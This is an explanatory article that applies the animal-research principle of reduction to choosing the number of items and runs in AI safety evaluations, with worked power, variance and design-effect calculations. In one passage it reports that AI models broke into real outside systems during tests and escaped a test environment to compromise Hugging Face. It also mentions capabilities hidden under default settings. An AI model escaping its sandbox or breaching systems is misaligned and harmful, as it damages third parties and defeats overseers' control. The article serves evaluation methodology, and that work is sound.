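# Reducing the number of runs in AI safety evaluations with experimental-design methods from animal research

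## Reduction in animal research and runs in model evaluation

Reduction is the principle that an animal experiment should use no more animals than it needs to answer its question. It is one of the "three Rs" of humane experimentation, along with replacement (swapping animals for material that cannot suffer) and refinement (making procedures less distressing for the animals still used). The zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch set out the three Rs in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), and several countries have since written them into law.

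Testing advanced AI models raises a similar problem of how many runs to use. Companies and government institutes evaluate frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, by giving them hundreds or thousands of tasks and recording what they do. Every attempt uses computing time, and some attempts are themselves risky. Many of the methods that animal researchers use to reduce the number of animals are statistical and do not require living subjects. But some methods work by controlling biological variation, and language models may have little comparable variation to control.

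### What Russell and Burch meant by reduction

The Universities Federation for Animal Welfare (UFAW), a British society that wanted to make animal welfare an applied science, commissioned the book in 1954. *Recovering The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (Kirk, 2017) describes how carefully UFAW approached the subject. The quarrel over vivisection had threatened the society at its founding in 1926, and it said nothing about laboratory animals until 1942, when scientists themselves began to complain about the poor quality of the animals they could buy. The book, written mostly by Russell, was difficult, and few people read it. In *The Three Rs* (2005), Russell recalled that he and Burch were amazed to find that the idea had suddenly taken off around 1980, after two decades of little or no notice.

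Russell and Burch defined reduction as using fewer animals to obtain "information of a given amount and precision", so using fewer animals and learning less does not count. Russell noted that an experiment with too many animals wastes the surplus, while one with too few wastes them all because it supports no conclusion. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* (Louis-Maerten, Rodriguez Perez et al., 2024) likewise interprets the definition as requiring just enough animals for adequate statistical power. It adds that "adequate" is imprecise, because power depends on the design, the statistical test and the experimenter's assumptions about data not yet collected.

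### Variance, standard error and power

The number of animals an experiment needs depends mostly on how much the animals differ from one another. Russell pointed out that if all the animals in a population were identical, any one of them could represent the rest. The usual measure of these differences is the variance, the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the measurement.

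Michael Festing, a geneticist who spent much of his career teaching experimental design to animal researchers, gives an example in a 2011 fact sheet for ANZCCART, an Australian and New Zealand body concerned with the care of research animals. An experimenter wants to know whether a drug causes anaemia. In CD-1 mice, a common outbred stock, the red blood cell count averages 9.00 trillion cells per litre with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the variance is 0.68², or about 0.46.

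Suppose the experimenter measures 40 such mice. The standard error is the typical difference between their average and the true average of the stock. For independent observations, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, which here is 0.68/√40, or about 0.11. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 8.8 to 9.2. Over many studies, intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many mice.

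Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Festing takes a fall from 9.0 to 8.5 as the smallest that would indicate anaemia. At the conventional 5% significance level, where 5% of experiments on a drug with no effect give a false alarm, he estimates that detecting this fall requires about 35 mice per group for 80% power and about 43 for 90%. Inbred mice, which are genetically almost identical, have a standard deviation of only 0.25 on the same measurement, so six to eight per group are enough.

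The experiment needs fewer inbred mice only because their variance is about seven times smaller. The group size falls somewhat less than sevenfold, because very small groups estimate the variance poorly and need a margin. The experimenter learns as much about a difference of 0.5 with less than a fifth of the animals. Festing also advises aiming for power above the usual 80 to 90% where a miss could have serious consequences, and gives the example of a study that fails to detect toxicity. Failing to detect a dangerous capability in a safety evaluation is the same kind of mistake.

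### Three routes to fewer animals

Russell and Burch's chapter on reduction covers three ways to use fewer animals: research strategy, the control of variance, and the design and analysis of experiments. Festing (2018) still used the same three headings in his teaching slides.

Research strategy concerns which experiments to do, including whether a hypothesis guides the choice or the laboratory tries everything. Controlling variance means making the animals and their circumstances more alike before the experiment begins. Russell and Burch noted that removing an unwanted source of variance immediately gives greater precision, "and hence fewer experimental animals". Design and analysis deal with the remaining variance by arranging comparisons so that it affects them less and by drawing the right conclusions from the results.

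The two men claimed no originality in design and analysis. Russell names the books they relied on, chiefly *The Design of Experiments* by the statistician R.A. Fisher, and says they also included sequential analysis, then a recent technique. In sequential analysis, the experimenter examines the results as they accumulate and stops once they are sufficient. He thought this kind of reduction needed education more than research, because the principles already existed and experimenters were not applying them. Festing's later surveys of biomedical papers supported his view. They found many elementary errors serious enough to invalidate whole experiments.

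The control of variance did call for a new concept. Biologists already had the genotype, an animal's inherited constitution, and the phenotype, the relatively stable body that results when a genotype develops in a particular environment. A drug test measures neither. It measures a brief reaction, such as an organ's response to a hormone or an animal's response to a poison, and Russell and Burch named this the dramatype. They drew its causes as a path diagram, a kind of chart in which each arrow means that variation in one thing contributes to variation in the next. In outline:

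> genotype + rearing environment → phenotype
>
> phenotype + test environment → dramatype

Two mice may react differently to the same dose because they inherited different livers, one grew up underfed, or one was cold when injected. These causes also interact, so a genetic difference may matter under one kind of rearing and hardly at all under another. An experimenter who wants uniform responses therefore has to control both the phenotype, through breeding and rearing, and the conditions of the test. Russell and Burch warned against assuming that any constant test environment will do.

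### From an item to a safety claim

A model evaluation also ends in a brief response under test conditions, though it involves much more than that response. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the design into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into computer systems. It starts with a collection of items, each of which is one question, task or scenario. Here, an item might be a small isolated server with a planted weakness and a secret file that the model must retrieve. The model cannot operate a server by itself, so the institute builds a harness, which consists of a system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a set of tools such as a command line, and a control loop that carries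 out the model's commands and returns the output. A run is one complete attempt at one item, and a full pass is one run of every item.

A repeat is a second run of the same model on the same item, and its result can differ from the first. Language models produce text piece by piece, and the software usually draws each piece at random from those the model rates as likely. A one-word difference early in a long attempt can change how the rest of it goes.

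A judge then scores each run. For the server task, the judge can be a short program that checks whether the model found the secret. For a written answer, it may be a human expert or, more often, another language model following a marking guide. The evaluation's result is the average score, which the institute uses to argue for a safety claim, perhaps that the model adds little to what an unskilled attacker could already do.

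That last step is a large one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they begin, partly because the definition limits what they may claim from the results. It also warns that a model may have abilities that it does not display under default settings. A low score on the server tasks could mean that the model is harmless or that the harness failed to bring out its abilities, and more runs through the same harness cannot show which explanation is right. The guidance also asks evaluators to check any automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

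Most of the tests in that guidance measure capability (what a model can do). Other safety evaluations measure propensity (what a model tends to do when nobody asks for harm) or the strength of its safeguards against a determined user. Their result is often a harm rate, the share of runs that produce the harmful behaviour under a stated procedure and judge.

### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

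Russell and Burch's diagram applies quite well to model evaluation. Training corresponds to heredity and rearing, the harness and prompt correspond to the test environment, and a run corresponds to a response.

| Animal experiment | Model evaluation | Where the likeness weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype and rearing | Weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and the training that sets them | Developers can copy the weights exactly; even inbred animals grow up slightly different |
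| Phenotype: the adult animal | The finished model | An animal remembers its last test; a model starts afresh unless the harness gives it a memory |
| Test environment | Harness, prompt and sampling settings | Software is easier to hold constant than a laboratory, but small changes of wording can matter |
| Dramatype: one response | One run | A run can last seconds or many hours |
| Measurement of the response | The judge's score | A judge may itself be a language model, with errors of its own |
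| Sample of animals | Sample of items | The uncertainty moves from subjects to situations |

The main difference between animals and models is that models can be copied exactly. An evaluator can start a thousand copies of a model, and every one will be the same subject as long as the company serving the model does not alter it in the meantime. In the anaemia example, nearly all the reduction in the number of mice came from replacing varied mice with uniform ones. Copies of a single model are already uniform, so evaluators cannot reduce the number of runs further in this way.

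Much other variation remains. Item variance arises because some items are harder than others, and run variance is the variation among repeats of the same item. If a model retrieves the secret in nine of ten repeats on one server and in two of ten on another, the difference between the servers is mainly item variance, while the one failure on the easier server is run variance. The harness and the judge can each add more variation.

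A pharmacologist tests some mice to learn about mice in general, or about people. An evaluator already has the one model that the claim concerns, and uses a sample of situations, the test items, to learn how it behaves across a wider range. An evaluator who ran ten thousand repeats on 20 servers would learn precisely how the model performs on those servers, but almost nothing more about how it would perform on another one. The evaluator therefore cannot simply divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs to get the standard error. The calculation needs the number of experimental units, the smallest things that count as independent observations for the claim in question, and a run is not always one of them.

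For some claims, subjects vary again. The claim that a training method makes models safer covers all the models the method might produce, so one trained model is a sample of one, however many copies of it are running.

Because models can be copied exactly, evaluators can also return the same model to the same starting point and change a single word of the prompt, or test two models on identical items. An animal, by contrast, is slightly changed by taking a test. Experimental design and analysis therefore probably have more to offer model evaluation than breeding uniform subjects, which helped mouse research greatly. Controlling variance still has a smaller role in keeping the harness and the judge constant.

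### Reasons for wanting fewer runs

The usual reasons for reducing the number of runs are cost and time. The International Network tells evaluators to choose numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against budget, and notes that third-party evaluators will often be short of resources. Researchers at Stanford University (2025) describe a method for evaluating models with far fewer questions as faster, fairer and less expensive. A multiple-choice question costs very little to run, but an item costs far more when a model works on it for hours with tools or an expert must read the answer. Halving the cost of such items can determine whether an evaluation takes place.

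Some tests are also dangerous to run. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents concerns Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fewer runs mean fewer opportunities for such accidents, but halving the runs can be expected to halve the opportunities at most. A properly sealed test environment would do much more, so preventing accidents is only a weak, supporting reason to reduce runs.

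The remaining reason to reduce runs is the welfare of the subject, which also motivated Russell and Burch. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, the paper adds, the number of systems in use could grow very quickly. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) cites the three Rs as a source of guidance for experiments on systems that may be conscious. It suggests limiting possible suffering by, among other things, running fewer instances of a model for less total time. Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to think that any existing system was conscious, and meant their principles as preparation for systems that might be.

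Applying reduction to evaluations requires deciding whether the subject is the run or the model. If each run is a separate subject, cutting runs is reduction in Russell and Burch's sense. If the model is the subject, a thousand runs are a thousand procedures on one individual, and the concern is closer to refinement, which deals with how long procedures last and how bad they are. Butlin and Lappas list how to count AI systems at risk of suffering among the unanswered questions. Long and colleagues warn against attributing welfare to systems that have none as well as against overlooking it in systems that do. Weakening a safety test to protect a system with no interests would leave people less protected without benefiting the system. On present evidence, welfare is a reason to avoid unnecessary runs but hardly a reason to accept a less reliable result.

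### Borrowed from Fisher, not from Russell and Burch

Nobody appears to have explicitly applied Russell and Burch's idea of reduction to the number of runs in a model evaluation. Butlin and Lappas come closest, but they write about experiments on possibly conscious systems. They suggest running fewer instances but give no method for keeping the information constant, as reduction requires.

Both fields use Fisher's statistics, each for its own purposes. Fisher introduced the term "variance" and the practice of dividing it among its sources. This practice remains central to reduction in animal research; a recent guide, *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (2026), rejects simply enlarging the sample and calls reducing variation "the key to reducing animal numbers". At the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach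 to the scores of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Their statistical models separate the sources of variation in the scores and estimate how difficult each item is, and in many cases they measured the uncertainty of the results more precisely than current techniques do.

A more precise analysis can also let evaluators reach the same precision with fewer runs. But the International Network calls it an open research question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice.

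## Calculating how many runs a safety claim needs

The number of runs an evaluation needs depends on the claim it must support. For example, a model might help with some of the harmful requests (items) in a test set and refuse the rest. An evaluator might want to claim that the model's harm rate is about 20%, that model B has a lower harm rate than model A, that the harm rate is below some limit, or that the model can do a certain harmful thing. One run can be enough to support the last claim, while the others may take hundreds or thousands.

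### Four kinds of claim

A claim that the rate is about 20% needs a margin of error. Suppose the evaluator wants to be within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a yes-or-no score with average p, the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the margin is 1.96 standard errors. Setting 1.96 × √(0.16/n) equal to 0.03 gives

> n = 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.03² ≈ 683

independent items, each run once. The evaluator has to guess the rate before measuring it. If it turns out to be 50%, the 3-point margin takes 1,068 items.

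The number of items needed to show that a rate is below a limit depends on how far below it the true rate lies. Suppose the limit is 25% and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of passing a model whose rate is exactly 25%. A model with a true rate of 20% then needs about 440 items to have an 80% chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 10% needs only about 40, although 40 items would measure its rate to within 9 points at best. Toxicologists save animals in the same way. Festing and Altman (2002), in *Guidelines for the Design and Statistical Analysis of Experiments Using Laboratory Animals*, point out that a laboratory may not need a precise lethal dose to put a chemical in the right toxicity class, and that some designs for this purpose use fewer animals.

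A single success can show that a model is capable of something, provided the model could not have guessed or memorised the answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Failures are much less informative. If a model succeeds on an item in 10% of runs, ten runs will all fail about a third of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

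The claim that B is safer than A concerns a difference between two scores, and it has a sample-size formula of its own.

The evaluator has to choose the claim first because different claims need different designs. Running a few promising items many times is a good way to look for a capability but a poor way to estimate a rate. Choosing the claim after seeing the results also makes the calculated error rates wrong. If an evaluator sees a rate of 20% and only then sets a limit of 25%, the risk of error is no longer the 5% used in the calculation.

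### How animal researchers justify their numbers

Most animal researchers use a power analysis like the one in the anaemia example, which starts from a standard deviation and the smallest effect worth detecting. *Challenging current scientific practice* (2024) contrasts power analysis with the habit of using 8 to 12 animals per group for convenience. Under the EQUATOR Network's *2b. Sample Size Justification*, part of a set of reporting guidelines for animal studies, researchers who made such a calculation should publish its inputs.

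When a miss would be serious, researchers can set the power well above the usual level. Festing and Altman mention tests of vaccines for virulence that use 99%. An equally careful evaluator has to work out which error is dangerous. In the vaccine test, it is failing to detect virulence, and more power makes that less likely. The test against a 25% limit starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe, so the dangerous error is passing a model that should fail. The significance level controls the risk of that error, and lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the number of items needed from about 440 to about 720.

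Sometimes a researcher can supply neither a standard deviation nor an effect worth detecting. The resource equation, which Festing and Altman take from Mead (1988), is a rule of thumb for such cases:

> E = N − B − T

Here N is the number of animals minus one, B the number of blocks (groups of similar animals) minus one, and T the number of treatment groups minus one. E is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating how much animals vary under the same treatment. E should be between 10 and 20, because below 10 each further animal adds a good deal of information and above 20 it adds little. *Transcriptional profiling unveils type I and II interferon networks*, a study of gene activity in mice, had two groups and no blocks, which gave 12 to 22 animals per dataset. The researchers could not do a power analysis because they did not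 know the variability or what size of effect would matter.

A sample size from the resource equation does not guarantee that the study will detect any particular effect. *Dexamethasone-Induced Insulin Resistance and Hepatic Metabolic Dysfunction* used the equation to choose six animals per group, and therefore described its work as exploratory and not formally powered.

The equation is of little use for safety claims. It applies to measurements such as weight, and Festing and Altman warn that it tends to assume large effects. For a single model, it would allow at most 21 items, and a harm rate of 20% on 21 items has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A sample that small might be enough for a first trial of a harness.

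### More items or more runs per item

The calculations so far gave each item one run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items and splits the variance of a model's average score into two parts. For n items with K runs each,

> variance of the average = (item variance + run variance / K) / n

and the standard error is the square root of this. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra items shrink both.

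In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success varies evenly across items from 0 to 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. Suppose the evaluator can afford 1,000 runs:

- 1,000 items run once: (1/12 + 1/6) / 1,000 = 0.00025, a standard error of 1.6 points.
- 100 items run ten times: (1/12 + 1/60) / 100 = 0.001, a standard error of 3.2 points.

The second evaluation is no more precise than running 250 items once each, so three-quarters of its runs added no precision and had no advantage over runs on new items.

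In Miller's example, four runs per item halve the variance, and even unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of it. Repeated runs can help even less in real evaluations. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average across the models, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

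Neither result transfers directly to harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). They expect repeated runs to help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. A model that refuses a borderline request in some runs and answers it in others could have a much larger run variance.

Item variance matters only if the claim extends beyond the items in the test. If the claim concerns only these 100 requests, they are not a sample from a larger set, so the variance of the estimate is the run variance divided by the total number of runs. The standard error of the second evaluation above then falls from 3.2 points to 1.3. Wang thinks this narrower reading is rarely appropriate, because most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability. It suits a driving-theory test with published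 questions, and perhaps a short list of specific dangerous procedures.

Even for a fixed list, an evaluator who runs each item only once can't tell how precise the score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs would agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact score, but nobody can know whether they would agree without repeating some tasks. With a budget of 1,100 runs, the researchers ran every task once and a random 220 a second time, then used the number of disagreements to set the width of the interval around the score. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 runs picked at random from all 4,400 planned runs, and the median reduction in width was 31%.

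### The best number of runs per item

If new items cost nothing, the formula favours running each item once and spending everything on more items. But an item for a dangerous-capability test may need an expert to write it, solve it and check it. Suppose a new item costs c_item before anyone runs it, and each run costs c_run. A budget then buys

> n = budget / (c_item + K × c_run)

items. Substituting this into the variance formula and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on K:

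> item variance × c_run × K, and run variance × c_item / K

The first grows with K and the second shrinks. Their product is the same whatever K is, so their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

> K = √( (run variance / item variance) × (c_item / c_run) )

Zhou and colleagues use the same formula. With the variances from Miller's example the first ratio is 2, and if an item costs as much as 50 runs, K = √(2 × 50) = 10. The split that wasted most of the runs when items were free is now the best one. With a budget worth 6,000 runs, the choices look like this:

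| Runs per item | Items the budget buys | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 109 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 85 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 60 | 3.8 |

Anything from 5 to 20 runs per item is nearly as good as 10, so rough figures for the costs and variances are enough. Running each item only once would take about twice the budget here to match the best design. On the programming problems, where the run variance was only 0.28 times the item variance, the best number at the same costs would be about four runs per item.

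Animal researchers who can take several readings from one animal must choose between taking more readings and using more animals. According to *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?*, studies typically take several blood pressure readings a day from each rodent because blood pressure is so sensitive to the surroundings. Festing and Altman advise estimating the variance at each level, such as between animals and within each animal, and considering it together with the costs. For example, if microscope fields from one animal differ greatly, examining more fields is usually better than using more animals.

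Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of more than 70 evaluations created by the UK AI Security Institute with two partners, has a different rule. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), the evaluator runs 100 random items ten times each, estimates the run variance and the item variance, and chooses K, the number of runs per item, so that run variance / K is much smaller than the item variance. The evaluator judges how much smaller it should be. In Miller's example, run variance / K is a fifth of the item variance with ten runs and a tenth with twenty.

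This rule does not account for the resources needed to add a new item. That is reasonable for an existing benchmark when the evaluator will use every item, because more runs are then the only way to gain precision, but it is wasteful when usable items are left over. Even if new items required no resources, the rule could lead to ten runs per item when one would be best.

The trial also takes many runs, 1,000 in total. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a usable estimate of how much further runs could help, though a single run cannot separate item variance from run variance. Each item's average still contains some run variance, so the variance of these averages overstates the item variance, by 20% in Miller's example with ten runs per item. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the run variance divided by the number of runs per item,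 which matters most when there are few runs.

Evaluators can give some items more runs than others. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a two-step method called Neyman allocation. The evaluator first runs each item a few times to estimate how much its score varies, then divides the remaining runs among the items in proportion to their standard deviations. This avoids repeating items that always give the same result. But the first step can miss rare harms. An item that produces harm in one run out of ten will produce none in three runs 73% of the time, and would then receive no more runs.

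### Intervals for small evaluations

The margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a normal distribution, but evaluations with expensive items may have only a few dozen scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed scores, also fell short of 95%.

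The approximation fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 20 harmful requests, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 20 refusals don't prove that the model never complies.

Less extreme results can mislead too. Suppose the model helps with 2 of the 20 requests. The normal approximation gives an interval from −3% to 23%, which includes impossible values and would let the model pass a limit of 25%. Three other methods do better:

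- The Wilson interval contains every rate that is compatible with the result, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. Here it runs from 3% to 30%.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the truth at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary, here 1% to 32%.
- A Bayesian interval starts by treating every rate as equally likely and updates on the results. The middle 95% of the updated distribution runs from 3% to 30%.

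All three leave open whether the model is below the limit. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. They don't name a sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe, and see little reason to look for one, because those two intervals are as easy to use and do no worse on large samples. The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) computes the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

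These three intervals assume that every score is independent, so an evaluator cannot count 20 items run ten times each as 200 independent results. Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions fall into related groups, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried. Repeated runs of one item also form a related group.

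## Identifying what counts as an independent observation

The sample-size formulas assume independent items, but the items in a real evaluation are often related. A set of 1,000 harmful requests may consist of 50 requests in 20 wordings each. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others, so the 1,000 results provide far less information than 1,000 independent ones would. Animal researchers have the same problem with mice that share a cage.

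### Cages, litters and false replication

Suppose a researcher keeps eight mice in four cages, two to a cage, and puts a drug in the drinking water of two of the cages. By the rule in Festing's fact sheet for ANZCCART, the sample size is four. The experimental unit is the smallest division of the material that can receive its own treatment. Mice that drink from the same bottle cannot receive different treatments, so the unit here is the cage. The unit is the mother when a researcher treats a pregnant mouse and measures her pups, and it is the room when a study tests whether rats in the same room affect how well mice breed.

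A fight or a mild infection can affect every mouse in a cage. If one cage holds all the mice given a drug and another holds all the untreated ones, researchers can't tell an effect of the drug from an effect of the cage. Adding more mice to the same two cages would not help. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes a similar case, with one treated rat, one untreated rat and 100 brain cells examined in each. Even with 200 measurements, any difference between the groups could simply be a difference between the two rats.

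Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, call this mistake pseudoreplication, or false replication. They count units as independent only if the researcher assigns each one to a treatment separately, treats each one separately, and keeps the units from influencing one another. The second condition guards against a single error affecting many units. For example, if a technician mixes a bottle of the drug at double strength, every mouse treated from that bottle gets a double dose.

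They then checked 200 papers in which researchers had treated a parent and measured its offspring, a design for which regulators give clear rules. In 22% of the papers, researchers had counted the right unit, in 46% they had not, and 32% gave too little information to tell. Reanalysing the data by litter corrects the calculation but can leave a sample too small to be useful, so researchers need to choose the unit before they begin.

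### How the claim decides the unit

The same data can have different sample sizes for different claims. Lazic and colleagues imagine a researcher who shows one monkey 100 pictures in random order and records how one of its neurons responds. The sample size is 100 for a claim about that neuron, but only one for a claim about monkeys.

A claim about a single model is usually of the first kind, and its units are the items. If several items share a source, such as a template, a reading passage or a software project, it is safer to treat each source as one unit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a test prompt, its paraphrases and all answers to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

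In red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, the unit can be larger still. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) counts a hundred prompts as one trial when an expert chooses each one based on the model's previous answer. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

Kaur also shows how a published result can mix two units, prompts and responses. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But users receive responses, and readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were.

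### Claims about a training or improvement method

For a claim about a training method, each separately trained model is one independent observation, and these models differ from one another, much as animals do. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned five copies of each model, changing only the random seed between copies. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase differed among the five copies, sometimes considerably.

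Retraining a model is expensive, so researchers are tempted to repeat only the cheaper parts of an experiment. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models both safe and helpful, sampled five answers per prompt from one trained version of each model because retraining every model from several seeds was too expensive. The paper acknowledges that this measures only the randomness of the answers.

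*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) shows how much such a substitution can miss. The experiment tested whether models can improve their harness, the software through which they act. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model wrote a harness for playing the games, received a record of its performance on five of them, and revised the harness twice. The researchers then tested every version on 20 other games. They call a harness and its revisions a lineage, and they produced 27 lineages, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

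The two revisions raised the average score by 2.8 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. Each of the 27 lineages played 20 games before revision and 20 after, which gives 540 paired results, but the sample size for this claim is the 27 lineages. Lineages from the same model differed greatly. Three that GPT-5.6 Sol produced at the same setting changed by +33, −15 and −11 points. The researchers retested the first two lineages three times each, and the large gain and the large loss both reappeared, so chance in the individual runs cannot explain them.

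The standard deviation of the 27 changes was 11.92 points, so the standard error of their average was 11.92/√27, or 2.29 points. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true average change that the study would probably have detected. At 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 6.4 points. A more exact calculation for small samples gives 6.7 points.

Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on the same games to see what repeats could add, and found a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If every version varied that much, run variance would account for about 32 (2 × 3.99²) of the total variance of 142 in the changes. Unlimited repeats would remove that part but not the variance from differences between lineages, so the minimum detectable effect would fall only to about 5.9 points.

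This figure depends on a single harness being typical. If the standard deviation between repeats were 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 2.1 points, and repeating would be well worth it. At the measured standard deviation, adding lineages is a better use of money. The researchers estimate that testing every version ten times would add about $145,000 to the cost of the study. A study with 126 lineages, enough to detect a change of 3 points, would cost about $85,000 in total.

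### The design effect

Related items usually fall between full independence and pure repetition, and the design effect measures where they fall in that range. Suppose an evaluation has V items from each source. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same source, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between sources. At ρ = 0, items from the same source are no more alike than items from different sources, and at ρ = 1 they all give the same result.

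If each score has variance σ², the sum of the V scores from one source has a variance made up of V individual variances and V(V − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

> Vσ² + V(V − 1)ρσ² = Vσ² × [1 + (V − 1)ρ]

If the items were independent, the variance would be only Vσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of items by it gives the number of independent items that would provide the same precision. Even a small ρ can make the design effect large when V is large. In one of Kaur's illustrations, 25 prompts from each template with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 such prompts provide about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

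The same formula applies to repeated runs, with the item as the source and its runs as the related scores. In the earlier example of 100 items run ten times each, item variance was a third of the total, so ρ is 1/3 and the design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4. The 1,000 runs were therefore equivalent to only 250 independent observations.

Adding more items to a fixed number of sources soon stops helping, because R sources are equivalent to at most R/ρ independent items, however large V becomes. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) measured this on 100 templates for school mathematics problems, each filled in with 20 different sets of details. Differences between templates made up 93% of the variance of a model's score, so unlimited further versions would have reduced the standard error by at most 3.4%. Halving it would have taken about 400 templates.

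### The cost of drawing items from few sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether the design effect can predict the precision of an evaluation before anyone runs it. The first test used a small mathematics model and GSM-Symbolic, the English benchmark that the multilingual one builds on. The simulated evaluations differed only in their number of templates, and each had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts at each problem.

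| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Share of 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 |

The intervals in the last column treat all 100 problems as independent. They were about 13.5 points wide in every row, so an evaluator who had used ten templates could not have told from the width that the interval missed the true score half the time. Qiu notes that a 10-point difference between two models could be noise in such an evaluation.

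Tasks from one source can also be much less alike. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories (collections of code for one software project), and for a typical AI system the repositories account for only about 3% of the variance in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories had 1.25 times the standard deviation of 40 random tasks. The number of items needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the 40 tasks were equivalent to about 26 random ones (40/1.25²). Five tasks from each of eight repositories did slightly better than 40 random tasks, because a random draw leaves the share of each repository to chance.

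The average score was biased as well as less precise. Giving every repository the same chance of selection, whatever its size, pulled the average 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks, a bias that the standard error does not measure.

The predictions were good on average. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated the variances from a small pilot study based on 15 of the original questions. From these estimates, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 3.49 times that with 100 templates, and the measured ratio on other questions was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and predictions from a single division were wrong by up to 16%.

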